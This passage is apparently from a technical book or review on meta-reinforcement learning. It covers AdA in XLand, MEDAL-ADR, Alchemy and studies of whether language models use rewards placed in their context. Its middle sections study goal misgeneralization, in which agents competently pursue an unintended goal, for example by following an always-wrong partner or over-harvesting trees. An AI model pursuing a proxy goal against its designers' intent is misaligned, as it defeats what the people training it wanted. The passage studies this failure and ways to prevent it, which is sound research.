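*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with *production rules*, inspired by an earlier benchmark called Alchemy. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the new objects replace the ones in the condition. The list can be empty, in which case the original objects disappear without replacement.

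The task generator starts with a goal, which is now a single relation between two things, or its negation. It then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects it needs. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up an essential object and make the trial impossible to complete. Finally, the generator chooses at random what to hide. It can hide a whole rule, a particular object wherever it occurs in the rules, or the relation that triggers a rule. The agent receives a coded list of the rules with the hidden parts marked as hidden.

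Two tasks can therefore look identical and have the same goal, yet require the agent to combine different objects. This rewards an agent for finding out which task it is in. The rules can generate at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the researchers drew a large pool of them before training.

| | XLand agents (2021) | AdA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Own goal | Given | Given |
| Own reward | Not observed | Observed after each step |
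| How objects combine | No such rules | Partly or wholly hidden in many tasks |
| Layout of the world | Found by exploring | Found by exploring |
| Co-players' goals | Hidden | Same as the agent's own |
| Time on one task | One run of two minutes | One to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds |

AdA observes its rewards, so it has the evidence it would need to infer a hidden goal. But training did not require it to learn how, because the goal was always in its input. The studies of memorization showed that a network gains little from inferring an answer from experience when it can read that answer from its input. AdA values a black cube in one task and ignores it in another, but it can do this by reading the goal. It has to infer only the value of the things it uses to reach that goal.

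### How AdA learns and remembers

AdA is trained the same way as RL², with memory kept between trials. The world resets to the same arrangement before each trial, except for the direction the agent faces. At each step the network receives a small colour image, the goal, the rules, its previous action and reward, and the number of trials and amount of time left.

The memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal activity from earlier steps. In the standard version, each of six layers draws on 300 stored steps. Each layer builds on the one below, so information from 1,800 steps back can in principle reach the top layer, enough for six trials of the maximum length. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the transformer with a plain recurrent network of the same size, the agent failed to adapt. Letting the recurrent network attend to 64 stored memories recovered most of the transformer's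 performance.

From this memory, the network predicts rewards, values and its own action probabilities, both for the current step and for the next four. Its learning algorithm, Muesli, reduces three errors:

reward error = Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ)²

value error = Σᵢ (v̂ᵢ − Gₜ₊ᵢ)²

policy error = Σᵢ KL(π\*ₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ)

Here t is the current step and i runs from 0 to 4. Symbols with hats are predictions, r is the reward received, and G is an estimate of the return from that step onward. π\* is an improved policy that gives more probability to actions with higher estimated returns. The return continues across trial boundaries, so AdA's value estimate should include expected reward from later trials. Muesli also uses the one-step predictions to estimate the value of individual actions. A conclusive test of value gating would need these action-value estimates.

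Most tasks in the pool would be too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so a curriculum selects among them. The more successful of two methods keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks and trains the agent only on those. It scores each task by the average size of

|rₜ + γ v̂ₜ₊₁ − v̂ₜ|,

the temporal-difference error, and replaces the lowest-scoring task whenever it finds a better one. Only errors from the last trial count. Large errors in early trials may just mean that the agent is still exploring, but large errors in the last one suggest that it has not learned the task well. Both methods did much better than drawing tasks at random, and the archive was particularly helpful when the agent had many trials.

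The curriculum also changes the task distribution, so the prior that AdA should acquire depends on which tasks the curriculum selected at each stage. Researchers have calculated what a Bayes-optimal agent would do in bandit tasks, but the changing distribution would make it hard to do the same for an agent with AdA's experience.

For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller, previously trained teacher, a technique called distillation. Distillation was essential for large networks. Without a teacher, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher it did clearly better. Distillation helped even when the agent was the same size as its teacher, possibly because the agent avoided bad habits from early training. The main single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps. Including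 the teacher's training, this took about five weeks on 64 specialized chips, and the agent was still improving at the end.

### Working out which pair makes the cube

Bauer and colleagues handwrote 30 single-player test tasks, which they call probe tasks. In one, *Wrong Pair Disappears*, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at first. Under two hidden rules, one pair of objects turns into a black cube when they touch, and another pair vanishes. The two pairs share an object, so combining the wrong pair destroys something AdA needs.

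A simplified version shows how the values should change. Suppose there are only three objects, A, B and C. Combining A and B makes the cube, while combining B and C makes both vanish. The agent knows that one pair makes the cube and another pair vanishes, but not which pairs, and it considers all six possibilities equally likely. It has time to try several pairs in each trial, and a trial is worth 1 if the agent gets the cube and 0 otherwise.

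At the start, each pair is equally likely to make the cube, vanish or do nothing. If the first pair does nothing, one of the other two must make the cube and the other must vanish, so the agent's next attempt has an even chance of success. Trying any pair first is therefore worth 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. The table shows what each choice is worth as the first attempt of a trial, before and after the agent has learned something in an earlier trial.

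| First pair to try | Nothing known yet | B and C have vanished | A and B have made the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If B and C vanish, the trial is lost, but the chance that A is an ingredient of the cube rises from two in three to certainty, even though the agent may never have touched A. The agent doesn't know whether the other ingredient is B or C, but it can safely try each with A, because the wrong one will have no effect. If the agent instead succeeds with A and B, it learns that C is useless. Touching C to the wrong ingredient would lose the trial.

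Holding the black cube earns the same reward throughout. Discovering the rules changes only the value of the objects that lead to the cube, so the agent has to infer the rules but not the reward, and its goal doesn't change.

AdA's behaviour fits this pattern. In an example run with 20-second trials, it reached a dead end in the first trial and scored 0. It scored 13 in the second trial and 16 in the third, because it got the cube sooner and collected reward for longer. The improvement from the second trial to the third could come from repeating a successful route more efficiently. The change after the first trial is more informative, because the agent had no success to repeat. But avoiding a pair that had failed would have improved its chances even if it had not inferred that A must be an ingredient.

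### More trials, more tasks and larger networks

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with combinations of goal and rules that were not in the training pool. Bauer and colleagues divided AdA's reward in the last trial by the best reward of a version trained further on the test tasks. A score near 1 means AdA did about as well from memory alone as the version with extra training.

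AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks when given more trials. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of them with one trial and on 72% with 13, while its 20th-percentile score rose from 0.04 to 0.61. With a single trial, it matched an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse. AdA had not practised these tasks, but they contain the same kinds of objects, relations and rules as its training tasks.

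The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on the 30 probe tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how production rules work. Each then attempted every probe task once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Both AdA and the players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few trials. The comparison of improvement rates is more reliable than that of absolute scores, because some players experienced lag. Players also struggled with tasks that required very precise handling of objects, including one that AdA could solve.

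Another version of AdA trained partly on two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. On almost 90% of the test tasks, it improved with more trials. In *Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly*, a wall separates two copies of the agent that must pass objects to each other to make what they need. An object that one player can't use alone may become valuable once the other player is ready to receive it. On tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of AdA did much better than AdA with a randomly acting partner.

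Bauer and colleagues studied the effect of task variety by training agents on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, where a game is a goal and its rules. The larger had 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, particularly those they found hardest. A network with 75 million transformer parameters gained more from the larger pool than one with 23 million.

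The researchers take this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorize more also suggests this. But the comparison measured performance only on new tasks, so the larger network may instead have been better at learning from the additional variety. Comparing its scores on training tasks and new tasks would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also increased the number of worlds and games together, so it can't show whether AdA benefited more from new landscapes or new rules. Only new rules would directly exercise its ability to infer what objects are for.

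Larger networks also did better when the pool stayed the same. The networks ranged from 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters, or 41 million to 533 million parameters in total. Size helped most when the agent had many trials, so it seems to improve adaptation more than first attempts. Longer memories had a similar effect. Every network in these comparisons trained for the same number of steps, although larger networks need more computation per step. With equal total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million transformer parameters.

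The benefit of size also depended on variety. When all the tasks took place in an empty room, networks with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. In varied landscapes, performance kept improving with size up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that comparison. But the two groups had learned from different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

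### Where AdA's adaptation stops

In the *Spacer Tool* task, AdA has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. AdA has to push them with a third object instead. The human players could do this, but AdA couldn't. Situations that require such a tool are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA got little practice in training at valuing an otherwise useless object for pushing. Watching an expert human solve the task didn't help. Bauer and colleagues suggest that such tasks may be too different from those AdA trained on.

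How long AdA keeps improving also depends on the length of its training episodes. When these had at most six trials, AdA stopped improving after 13 trials. Training with up to 24 trials and a memory four times as long let it keep adapting in episodes lasting more than half an hour. A longer memory alone made no difference, because AdA had not learned to use it.

AdA does not seem to explore more when it has more trials ahead, even though it is told how many remain. The button example showed that information is worth more when there is time to use it, so an agent that gave up immediate reward for information should score lower in the first trial of a long episode. But across the test tasks, AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether the episode had one trial or eight.

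This could be the best policy in XLand, where looking for the right combination is often also the quickest way to earn reward. Bauer and colleagues also suggest that training may have discouraged patience, because rewards in every trial counted and later rewards were discounted. Either way, AdA's experiments with objects are not clear evidence that it values information the way a Bayes-optimal agent would.

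Demonstrations helped AdA. The researchers had an expert agent control the first trial while AdA received the usual observations, then let AdA take over. However many trials AdA had, its median score was higher with a demonstration than without one, though it was lower than the expert's. If the solution used one or two rules, AdA could often repeat it immediately. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. It also struggled with long routes through the landscape, probably because they did not fit in its memory.

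One of AdA's failures involved no hidden rules. Two tasks had the same layout, with a yellow cube along the right path and a black cube along the left. AdA did well when its goal was to find the black cube, but it tended to go left even when the goal was the yellow cube. On their website, Bauer and colleagues describe it exploring only the left path for several trials without earning reward. After one demonstration, it reliably went to the yellow cube.

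Training may have given AdA a preference for black cubes or for turning left. The two tasks can't distinguish these because the black cube is always on the left, but swapping the cubes would. Either way, AdA didn't overcome the habit quickly, even though it had been told its goal and could observe that it was earning no reward.

### A direct test of value gating

Bauer and colleagues report AdA's scores and routes, but not how its value estimates change when it discovers a rule. Their four *Same Signature* tasks would be a good place to start finding out. The tasks have the same goal, world, objects and number of hidden rules, so AdA can't tell them apart at the first step. In one, it only has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the last, it has to destroy a black sphere before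 making a yellow cube, or both will vanish.

A more controlled test could use two versions of *Wrong Pair Disappears*. In version 1, A and B make the cube and C is useless. In version 2, A and C swap roles. After AdA has discovered the rules, the researchers would start a new trial with either A or C already in its hand and everything else the same. They would then record AdA's value estimate and calculate

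D = [v(A, 1) − v(C, 1)] − [v(A, 2) − v(C, 2)],

where v(A, 1) is the estimate when AdA is holding A after experience with version 1. If AdA's valuation depends on the rules it has inferred, D should be positive. If it simply prefers one of the objects, D should be zero. The researchers would also need to check whether AdA keeps the more valuable object and puts down the other, since a network can compute an estimate without acting on it.

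A positive D could still mean only that AdA values whatever it was carrying when it last earned reward. The dead end can rule this out. If AdA has seen B and C vanish but has never made the cube, it has no reward to associate with A, but A should still become more valuable to it because A must be an ingredient. Replacing AdA's stored memory with one from the other version would then show whether the memory causes the change.

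This would still test instrumental value. To test whether an agent can infer its goal, researchers would have to remove the goal from its input and let it find out whether, for example, a black cube or a yellow one brings reward. Hiding the goal from AdA after training would not be a fair test, because AdA was always given its goal during training. The agent would need to train with hidden goals from the beginning.

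Open environments let more researchers run such experiments. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of open-source grid worlds modelled on XLand, with millions of ready-made tasks and some basic agents. Training runs at millions of steps per second, but the tasks are still difficult for those agents. Because the code is open, researchers can decide what to show the agent and what to hide. XLand-MiniGrid recreates XLand's variety of tasks but not its 3D world, so results from it would not directly confirm findings about AdA.

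Banyan, the 2026 environment Seth and colleagues used to study task diversity, is less suitable as it stands because its agents, unlike AdA, can't carry what they discover in one trial into the next.

The May 2026 version of *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* still treats AdA as the culmination of this line of work. It also notes that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once required specially designed training, and that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to tell whether these abilities amount to genuine meta-learning.

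## Agents that follow a familiar cue although the reward contradicts it

AdA sometimes took the wrong path for several trials while earning no reward, but one demonstration corrected it. The problem was more serious in MEDAL-ADR, an earlier DeepMind agent, which had learned to follow a partner that knew the way. When researchers gave it a partner that was always wrong, it kept following that partner and losing reward.

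### A partner that was always right

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), the agent MEDAL-ADR moves through a 3D landscape with obstacles and five coloured spheres. Its task is to keep visiting the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, in either direction. The order changes from run to run. The first sphere always gives a reward of 1. After that, the correct next sphere gives 1 and a wrong one gives −1. After a mistake, the agent can pick up the order from wherever it is.

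The agent is a recurrent network. Like RL², it receives its previous reward as an input and keeps its weights fixed during use. In training, a scripted bot accompanied the agent for parts of each run, disappearing and reappearing at random. An extra training objective made the network predict where the bot was, but the agent got no separate reward for following it. Following the bot led to reward only because the bot always went in the correct order.

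The agent learned to follow the bot reliably. In 1,000 tests, the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and every full cycle the agent completed went in the bot's direction. The agent could also repeat the route after the bot had left, but it couldn't solve the task if the bot was never there.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes what the same agent did with other partners, including an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong next sphere. The researchers ran 100 tests with each kind of partner. The agent did about as well as the expert when paired with one, but it also kept following the anti-expert and finished with a clearly negative score. Moving at random or doing nothing does far better, usually scoring 0 or 1.

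The scoring rules explain the size of the gap. An agent that follows an expert to 20 spheres scores 20, while one that follows an anti-expert to 20 spheres scores −18, because it earns 1 for the first sphere and loses 1 for each of the other 19.

Bhoopchand and colleagues had already observed this problem. In one run, their bot led the agent correctly for the first half and then began to make mistakes, but the agent kept following it. In another, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and left, and the agent repeated it alone. The researchers call this unsurprising, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts.

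### What the rewards could have told the agent

The agent had all the information it needed to find the correct order. Five spheres have 12 possible cyclic orders if direction doesn't matter. Suppose the correct order is A–C–E–B–D and back to A, and the anti-expert leads the agent to A, B, C and D in turn. A penalty for going from A to B rules out every order in which A and B are neighbours.

| Sphere visited | Reward | Orders still possible |
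|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 12 |
| B | −1 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

Three penalties are therefore enough to identify the order, even if the agent knows nothing about its partner. If it then visited the remaining 16 spheres correctly, it would score 14 instead of −18.

MEDAL-ADR had little reason to learn this in training. Whenever the bot was present, its route revealed the order, so the rewards added nothing, and the agent never needed them to judge the bot. The training curriculum also kept the agent dependent. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much it gained from the bot with the formula

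CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

A_full is the agent's score when the bot stays for the whole run, A_half is its score when the bot leaves halfway, A_solo is its score without the bot, and E is the bot's own score. CT is close to 1 for an agent that follows and remembers perfectly, and close to 0 for an agent that can find the order without help, because it does just as well alone.

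One agent was trained by the same general method as MEDAL-ADR in a small, flat world with four spheres and only three possible orders. It first learned to follow the bot and then to remember the route. With more training, it began to test orders against its rewards and no longer needed the bot, so CT fell back towards 0. The researchers wanted to study learning from others, so they prevented this last step in MEDAL-ADR. Their curriculum widened the range of worlds, obstacles and bot behaviour when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75, which kept the tasks too hard to solve alone.

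### A wrong goal or a missing skill

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* has two parts, competence and a wrong goal. An agent counts as competent if a little extra training would let it do the intended task well. A goal is just a task that the agent's behaviour accomplishes, so the agent need not represent it internally or want anything.

When the researchers turned MEDAL-ADR's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a failure of competence. With the anti-expert as its partner, the agent still steered around obstacles and kept up, so the researchers classify that behaviour as pursuit of the wrong goal.

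This contrast is weaker evidence of competence than it seems, because MEDAL-ADR can't find the correct order on its own. Part of its failure may therefore be a missing skill. Judging by the agent in the four-sphere world, more training might supply that skill, but confirming this would require retraining MEDAL-ADR. Even without the skill, MEDAL-ADR could have scored higher by standing still.

Other examples in the paper distinguish more clearly between an agent's skill and its goal. In the platform game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible. They were evidently running to the end and hitting the coin by accident. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make agents collect it anywhere.

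Another agent, which never stopped training, earned reward for chopping trees that grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was clumsy, it needed to improve in the same ways whether the goal was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some.

Researchers built most of these examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. DeepMind (2022) notes that its researchers had not designed the partner-following case, which makes that case more informative on this point.

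### Inference with a bad prior, or a habit

One explanation is that MEDAL-ADR does infer its task, but with a prior that excludes misleading partners. It would then resemble the button-pressing agent that gave task B a probability of zero and attributed every loss to chance. Training probably also let MEDAL-ADR attribute penalties to its own mistakes. An agent that follows a good partner clumsily will sometimes touch the wrong sphere, and the right response is to follow more closely.

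Alternatively, the network may have learned to move towards its partner and later retrace the route, without any belief about the order. In that case, the rewards would not affect its choices.

Both kinds of agent could earn the same return in training, so we can't use the argument that training produces Bayes-optimal agents to predict which kind will result. If good followers never touched a wrong sphere, the anti-expert's penalties would have zero probability in every training task. Applying Bayes' rule to those penalties would then mean dividing zero by zero, and the training objective would not constrain what the network did after receiving them.

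The curriculum is evidence for the habit explanation, because it kept the agent from reaching the stage at which agents learn to test orders. The agent's memory of the route is weak evidence for inference because, as Bhoopchand and colleagues point out, it may have memorized a path through the landscape rather than the order of the spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the bot leaves, while keeping the order the same.

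Flexible behaviour after watching an expert isn't proof of inference either. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated learners relied on simple social cues and acquired flexible representations of their surroundings without trying to infer the expert's goals or its model of the environment.

An interrupted demonstration could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the order is again A–C–E–B–D, but the bot shows only A, C and E before leaving for good. The agent doesn't know whether B or D comes next, and it tries D and receives a penalty. On the next lap, an agent that learns from rewards should go from E to B, while one that only retraces its route should go to D again. The bot also disappeared at random during training, so an interruption would not be entirely new to the network.

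If the agent corrected itself here but still followed the anti-expert, its prior that partners are reliable would probably be too strong. If it repeated the mistake, it would not be using rewards to work out the order. It could still be inferring the order from the bot's movements, and testing it with the spheres moved would help show whether it was.

### Do language models use the rewards in their context?

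Language models can also follow examples too closely. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a test in which researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown values. In each one, the computer asked for the unknown values before answering. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?"

Rewards in the prompt might correct such imitation. Language models often do better on a repeated task when the prompt contains their earlier attempts and the score of each, which looks like reinforcement learning without any change to their weights. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores matter by changing them while leaving the attempts in place.

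Qwen-3.5-9B first made 50 attempts at each of a set of programming problems and 10 at tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. The prompt showed up to ten earlier attempts with their true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or no rewards. The model did clearly better in all four cases than without any earlier attempts, and it improved at almost the same rate in each. Reversing the rewards lowered performance slightly on the programming problems.

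In a second experiment, the researchers gave six models a fixed set of five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and programming problem, 213 did no better than with no attempts in the prompt. Another 133 improved, but did no better with the true rewards than with random or reversed ones. Only 14 were reward-sensitive, meaning they did better with the true rewards than with either alternative.

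The figure of 14 is weaker evidence that models ignore rewards than it seems. If rewards made no difference and results never tied, the true rewards should still have come out best by chance in at least a third of the 147 combinations that improved, or about 49. The much lower count suggests that ties were common. The researchers' classification treats a tie as insensitivity to reward, but when a model solves a problem equally well with every version of the rewards, we can't tell from that problem whether the model uses them.

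A third experiment measured the effect more directly. The researchers recorded how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced the best or worst of ten earlier attempts.

| What the prompt contained | Reproduced the worst attempt | Reproduced the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Attempts with that attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

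The rewards influenced the model's output in the right direction, but seeing the worst attempt with its low score still made the model more than three times as likely to produce it as seeing no attempts at all. Position had a much larger effect than reward. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Explicitly telling the model to try something different barely reduced copying.

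Shuffling the lines of the attempts or inserting errors into them left performance about the same, while attempts at a different problem made it worse. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mainly imitate examples from the current task, and that rewards have a small effect.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The model scored its own steps, and the researchers alternately prompted it to try something new and to build on its best attempts. It solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% for a method that generates independent answers and picks the best. Performance fell when the researchers removed the rewards.

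In the most persuasive test, the model had to reconstruct abstracts of research papers, guided by a numerical reward. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. Its versions kept getting closer to the original over 200 attempts, while methods based on repeated sampling or written self-criticism soon stopped improving.

Song and colleagues also examined Qwen3-32B's 2,048 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. In 597 of them, attention to an attempt was correlated with its reward, compared with about 100 expected by chance. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models read the rewards, but the correlation doesn't show how much the rewards change the model's answers.

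| | Kwon and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to rewards | Reversed, randomized or removed | Set to zero or removed |
| Earlier attempts in the prompt | Up to 10 | As many as fit |
| Tasks | Programming, ScienceWorld | Game of 24, writing, ScienceWorld, contest mathematics, new abstracts |
| Models | Six small and mid-sized models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and several open models, including Qwen3-32B |

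Kwon and colleagues' design isolates the effect of the rewards better. When Song and colleagues removed the rewards, they also removed the instruction to build on the best attempts, so either change could explain the drop. Setting every reward to zero has a different drawback, because it labels good attempts as failures.

However, Kwon and colleagues tested open models with only 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models, and they note that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. Larger models may use rewards more. Reversing the rewards in the abstract-writing test with a large model would address the dispute directly, because the reward is the model's main guide to text it has never seen.

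Neither study covers agents trained by meta-RL. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents did depend on their reward input, which was their only evidence about the arms. MEDAL-ADR also received its rewards as input, but in training it could usually rely on its partner instead. A network that receives rewards as input therefore doesn't necessarily learn from them.

### Making rare contradictions count

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose correcting MEDAL-ADR by training it with more varied partners, including noisy ones and ones with their own aims, so that it could learn whom to copy and when to explore for itself. Noise alone would probably not be enough, because a noisy expert still heads for the right sphere, and MEDAL-ADR already coped with experts whose movements were up to 30% random.

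An agent that had learned this lesson would value following according to how reliable its partner seemed. Suppose a follower of a good partner touches a wrong sphere 10% of the time, while a bad partner always leads to a wrong one. Each penalty for touching a wrong sphere multiplies the odds that the partner is bad by ten. If one partner in ten is bad, a single penalty raises that probability to 53%. If one in a thousand is bad, it takes three penalties to reach 50%.

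However, if bad partners are rare, they may affect the average return too little for the agent to learn this. In the 20-sphere example, an agent that follows an anti-expert scores 32 points less than one that works out the order. If one run in a thousand has an anti-expert, always following the partner lowers the average score by 0.032 points, less than 0.2% of the 20 points available with a good partner.

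*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares two training objectives that treat such cases differently. Let θ be a task, Λ the training distribution and V(π, θ) the expected return of policy π. Ordinary training looks for

max_π E_{θ∼Λ} [V(π, θ)],

where a rare task counts only in proportion to its frequency. The alternative is

min_π max_θ [max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)].

The expression in brackets is the agent's regret on a task. Minimizing the largest regret forces the agent to do reasonably well on every task, however rare. In the partner example, the program that selects tasks would keep presenting anti-experts until the agent stopped following them.

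The researchers prove one result about each objective, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and the intended and wrong goals conflict in a share α of training tasks. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal in every task. If the goals then conflict in a share β of tasks after training, and pursuing the wrong goal can lower the return by more than C in each, the policy's average return can be more than βC below the best possible. By contrast, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the same tasks. The first result shows that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal, but doesn't show that it will.

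ACCEL, the most capable regret-based method in the maze experiments, keeps high-regret levels and makes small random changes to them. Given exact regrets, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three kinds of maze even when the cue and the reward conflicted in only one original level in 100,000. Ordinary training needed conflicts in 1% to 10% of levels. ACCEL could also succeed when no original level contained a conflict, provided its changes could create one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

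Exact regret is rarely available, and the version of ACCEL that did worse than ordinary training in *Keys and Chests* had to estimate it from the agent's own best attempts. When chests are scarce, the agent is unlikely to do well by chance, so its best score stays low and its estimated regret is small in exactly the levels where it has the wrong goal. An agent that always followed anti-experts would pose the same problem, since it would have no good score for comparison. In the environment with anti-experts, designers could use the score of a bot that knows the order.

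Regret is also harder to interpret when the task is hidden. The main guarantee assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, but MEDAL-ADR can't see whether its partner is reliable. Even an agent that works out the order after three penalties scores 14 instead of 20, so it still has some regret from not knowing the task. The researchers extend their guarantee to hidden tasks by allowing for the regret that no single policy could avoid. A program that selects tasks by total regret may still spend much of its time on tasks that are just hard to identify. AdA's curriculum, which selects tasks by prediction error, doesn't specifically target wrong goals either.

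The method also needs correct rewards in the rare tasks it selects, where designers are least likely to have checked the reward function. If one of those rewards is wrong, the program could repeatedly train the agent on the wrong behaviour.

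## Hidden structure, unfamiliar tasks and tasks that change midway

MEDAL-ADR had a partner to follow, so it had little need to learn from its rewards. Agents can also misjudge their task without such a shortcut. The rules may be too hard to learn, the task may be unlike any in training, or it may change after the agent has identified it.

### Alchemy's hidden chemistry

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) uses a 3D video game to study hidden rules. In each trial, the player has three stones, twelve potions in up to six colours, and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and points. The player earns a stone's points by dropping it into the cauldron. A marker shows each stone's current points (−3, −1, +1 or +15), so the player only has to infer what the potions do.

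The game draws a new set of rules, called a chemistry, for each episode of ten trials. The 167,424 possible chemistries share a structure. Only eight kinds of stone occur in an episode, and they correspond to the corners of a cube. Each potion colour moves stones along parallel edges of the cube, in one direction. The colours form fixed pairs with opposite effects, so green always undoes what red does. Some chemistries have missing edges, where no potion turns one kind of stone directly into another.

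Knowing this structure changes what a potion is worth. A stone worth +1 is one step from the stone worth +15. If no edges are missing, one of the six colours turns it into that stone, two lower it to −1, and three have no effect, so a colour picked at random leaves it worth 2.67 on average. If green has just lowered an identical stone to −1, an agent that doesn't know about the pairs can pick at random from the other five colours, which raises the average to 3.40. An agent that knows about the pairs can also rule out red, which only reverses green's effect and so wouldn't change this stone. This raises the average to 4.00.

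The ideal observer is given the structure, tracks every chemistry that is still possible, and searches for the best actions up to the end of the trial. It averaged 284 points per episode. A random heuristic, which dips one stone at a time into random potions until the stone is worth +15, averaged 146. After more than four million training episodes, two strong reinforcement-learning agents with memory, IMPALA and V-MPO, averaged 140 and 156 respectively.

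Poor vision or clumsy movement did not explain these scores, because V-MPO still averaged only 155 in a symbolic version that lists the features of every stone and potion and requires no navigation. It also had enough evidence, since its own actions effectively revealed the chemistry. But it used no fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer. Its choices were also closer to those of a simulated player that did not know about the pairs than to those of one that did.

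In the most informative test, the researchers added the true chemistry to V-MPO's input in the symbolic version, and the agent's score rose almost to the ideal observer's. Adding a list of the chemistries consistent with its experience so far helped nearly as much, and with that list V-MPO used fewer potions in later trials and took advantage of the pairs. V-MPO could therefore choose potions well when given a belief about the chemistry, but it had not learned to form that belief itself.

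Wang, King and colleagues largely fixed this by training V-MPO to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present, as well as to earn points. In the symbolic version, the agent then came close to the ideal observer without any extra information in the test. Its input already included the stones and potions, so the reporting task probably helped by improving how the network represented them. In the 3D version, the best scores required both this training and extra information about the chemistry.

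### Later attempts at Alchemy

In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021), researchers simplified the symbolic game step by step until an agent learned its principles. They concluded that agents need more efficient exploration during training and an architecture better suited to actions that refer to objects by position.

A network can learn much of the structure if it doesn't have to explore. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, gave a small transformer examples of potions acting on stones, left out one pair of potion colours, and had it predict what a missing colour would do. In successful training runs, it learned to do this even for new chemistries. It first narrowed its answers from 108 possible stones to the eight in the current chemistry. It then used the regular pattern of points to identify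 a stone's neighbours, and finally learned that the missing potion must lead to the other half of the cube.

Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, also separated learning the rules from learning to act. They trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from a million episodes of random play, a thousandth as many as V-MPO had in the symbolic game. Their agent used the transformer to simulate possible futures before each action and chose according to the results, without learning a policy or value function.

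| Search steps before each action | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79 |
| 500 | 162 |
| 1,250 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 252 |

With 10,000 search steps, the agent closed about three-quarters of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. With 100 steps, it did much worse than the heuristic, although the same transformer made its predictions. An agent with a good model of the rules can therefore still do badly if it can't calculate what its actions are worth.

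*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested language models, the newest from early 2025, on a text version. Without help, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat the random heuristic, but no model's score rose significantly over the ten trials. Gemini seems to have learned enough in the first trial to play well from the start. When the researchers asked the models to summarize their observations after each trial, every model except o4-mini improved significantly. The summaries contained no new evidence, so these models had apparently not made full use of what was already in their context.

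### Histories that training never produced

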